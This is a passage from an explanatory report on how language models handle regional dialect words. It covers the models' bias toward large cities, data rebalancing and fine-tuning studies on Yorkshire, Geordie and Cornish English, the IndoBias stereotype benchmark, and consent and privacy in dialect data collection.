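The search has to find the dictionary entry first, which is difficult when a dialect has no standard spelling. Someone looking up the Saarbrücken word for a newspaper might type one spelling while the dictionary lists another. Matching by sound or similar spelling would help, though it may return the wrong word. The related Mainz study did not test direct lookup, because its prompts included dictionary entries with similar spellings rather than the entry for the word in question.

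A model may still default to the largest city even when it retrieves a correct entry. DARE's label for *devil strip* is "chiefly northeast Ohio", where the largest city is Cleveland, so a model that has to name a town could answer "Cleveland" instead of "Akron". To prevent this, a developer can tell the model to answer no more precisely than the entry does. The developer can also tell it to quote the entry and its date so that the user can judge whether the entry is still valid.

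Dictionaries and atlases also have gaps, though these do not always favour cities. Traditional atlases record older rural speakers, so they may omit the capital and make a word that people also use there look purely rural. A dictionary written by volunteers may instead miss rural usage if most of them live in cities. When a word has no entry, the model relies on what it learned in training, including its default. A developer should therefore report the hit rate separately for words with and without an entry, and the share of each place's words that have one.

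A specialised classifier can provide information that a dictionary lacks, especially for speech. The best evidence that this works for dialect origin is the Hindi experiment, in which probes placed far more clips correctly than the language models did, though their advantage would probably shrink with new speakers and places. Classifiers can also have an urban bias, as the text system for locating tweets did. It is better for a developer to pass several places with their probabilities to the language model than only the classifier's first choice, because otherwise the user will not learn how close the second choice was.

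### Adding dialect to the training data

Training can change the information a model has stored about a word as well as how it answers. Developers can add sentences that state where expressions are used, add text or recordings whose place of origin is known, or rebalance the existing data so that less of it comes from the capital.

In the imaginary country, the capital produced 85 per cent of the text and the region 1 per cent, though the capital had only ten times as many speakers. To make the text match the ten-to-one ratio of speakers, a developer could use each document from the region 8.5 times or discard about 88 per cent of the capital's text. By the earlier calculation, the model's probability that someone who uses the regional word comes from the capital would then fall from 74 to 25 per cent. But repetition adds no new words, and discarding text loses other useful information. Rebalancing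 also had mixed results in the systems for locating Twitter users.

Fine-tuning needs less data. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in distinguishing national varieties of English, but the gain was smaller on real text than on artificial conversations. If the fine-tuning examples contain equal numbers of words from every place, the model may learn to assume by default that every place is equally likely. This can lower the probability it gives the capital, as calibration does.

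#### Yorkshire, Geordie and Cornish English

How well fine-tuning works depends on the quality of its examples, and people may disagree about what good dialect looks like. Li and de Wynter (2026), in *The Hrunting of AI*, studied this with Yorkshire English, Geordie (the dialect of Newcastle and the area around it), Cornish English, African-American English and, for comparison, West Frisian, a language of the Netherlands. They had models respond in each variety to 1,000 prompts, ranging from everyday conversation to maths, programming and cooking. Three native speakers of each variety then judged whether each response was good, meaning that it met six criteria, including correct grammar and the right dialect.

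Li and de Wynter examined whether a model could replace the human judges, which would make training data cheaper to collect. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on some of the human judgements and tested it on 203 other responses per variety. The table gives agreement between the human judges as Gwet's AC1, where 1 is complete agreement and values near 0 are close to chance. The second column gives the range across the four models that wrote the responses.

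| Variety | Responses judged good | Agreement between people | Qwen3 correct before fine-tuning | Qwen3 correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American English | 80–96% | 0.98 | 87% | 92% |
| Yorkshire | 94–98% | 0.96 | 84% | 96% |
| Geordie | 53–71% | 0.67 | 64% | 63% |
| West Frisian | 7–39% | 0.61 | 72% | 77% |
| Cornish | 19–58% | 0.51 | 55% | 70% |

Among the English dialects, models were better judges where people agreed more. Li and de Wynter argue that a dialect with few speakers has few available judges and no settled standard, so people's judgements vary and models have trouble learning from them. They conclude that low agreement limits how much models can improve, and that fine-tuning does not remove the pattern and might amplify it.

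The evidence for amplification is mixed. Qwen3's agreement with the human verdicts rose from 0.81 to 0.96 for Yorkshire but only from 0.41 to 0.42 for Geordie, so the gap between them grew. Agreement for Cornish rose from 0.15 to 0.40, which narrowed its gap with Yorkshire.

The high scores for Yorkshire are also weaker evidence than those for a more balanced set of responses would be. People judged 94 to 98 per cent of the Yorkshire responses to be good, so a judge that always answered "good" would have been right about as often as the fine-tuned model. People also agree easily when nearly every response is good. Part of the link between human agreement and model performance may therefore come from the share of good responses rather than from how well people or models understood the dialect.

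Artificial examples did not make up for the shortage of human ones. When Li and de Wynter added examples that the best-performing model had written and labelled, results improved for Yorkshire and West Frisian, but accuracy for Cornish fell by 9.4 percentage points. Another method, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced accuracy for Cornish by 17.3 points. Developers are most likely to need artificial text for poorly documented dialects, but models are least able to write text in those dialects.

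The experiment tested the quality of dialect text, not where words come from, but some of the errors involved place. When asked for Cornish English, models sometimes wrote in Cornish, a separate Celtic language. They also used Scottish or northern English words that did not fit, particularly in Cornish English and Geordie. Data for place-of-origin questions can be labelled with where a speaker grew up, which avoids relying on a judgement of quality. Disagreement still matters when researchers decide which places use a word, so they should keep each speaker's answer. A majority vote would hide that some people in the capital also use the word.

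#### Models adapted to Indonesian languages

Better knowledge of local languages can come with stronger stereotypes. For *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they fit a common Indonesian stereotype, for instance by calling Sundanese people friendly or cold. The pairs exist in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference.

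Hanif and colleagues compared three models adapted to Indonesia or South-East Asia with the general models they are based on. The average score rose by 2.0 points for SeaLLM, 2.9 for Komodo and 6.1 for Sailor2. Sailor2 had the most extensive adaptation, and its score for Sundanese rose by 8.5 points.

The new text may have contained more stereotypes, or the general models may have understood the local languages too poorly to show a preference. A model that cannot read Javanese may score close to 50 by chance, and its score could move away from 50 once it learns the language, even if the new text is no more prejudiced than the old. The two smaller increases are also modest for a test with 544 pairs.

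Hanif and colleagues trained small models from scratch on different collections of text. The model trained on Indonesian web pages chose the stereotyped sentence in 58.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 55.5 per cent for Wikipedia and 54.6 per cent for news. Adding Javanese and Sundanese text raised the score in almost all the languages tested. The choice of training text therefore seems to affect the score, although better language understanding could explain part of the increase from adding Javanese and Sundanese.

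IndoBias gives developers a reason to run two tests after adding dialect text, one for places and one for stereotypes, although it did not test models on where words or speakers come from. Training might teach a model to place a Bavarian word correctly while strengthening its tendency to recommend farm work to Bavarian speakers.

### Consent and control over dialect data

The details that make dialect data useful can also identify the speakers. Neighbours may recognise a speaker from a recording labelled with a village, an age and an occupation. Replacing the village with a region protects the speaker better, but it removes the information needed to correct a bias towards large cities. Collectors can keep exact locations private and publish only regional labels, or let each speaker choose how precise the public label should be.

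Speakers also need to know what they are agreeing to. Someone interviewed for a dialect atlas decades ago could not have had language models in mind, and agreeing to academic research is different from agreeing to commercial training. A speaker who later withdraws can have a recording deleted from a collection, but this does not remove its influence from models already trained on it. Collectors should explain this in the consent form and ask for permission for training separately from storage and research.

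Researchers differ in how much control they keep over their data after publication. Li and de Wynter released theirs under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it for almost any purpose. They urge developers to work with native speakers before using the material for other dialects, but the licence does not require it. Hanif and colleagues plan to release IndoBias only to people who accept a policy on its use. This gives the researchers some control over misuse, but not the communities that the sentences describe. A local dialect society could have a say if the policy required its approval for new uses.

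Even when people consent to having their data collected, developers still have to decide whether a model should locate people at all. A system that reliably places a voice in a small town could help a stranger find someone who has moved away to escape violence, or help an official challenge an asylum seeker's account of where they grew up. Asking where an expression is used carries less of this risk than asking where a speaker is from. A developer can therefore train a model to explain where people say *devil strip* without training it to guess speakers' home towns from recordings.
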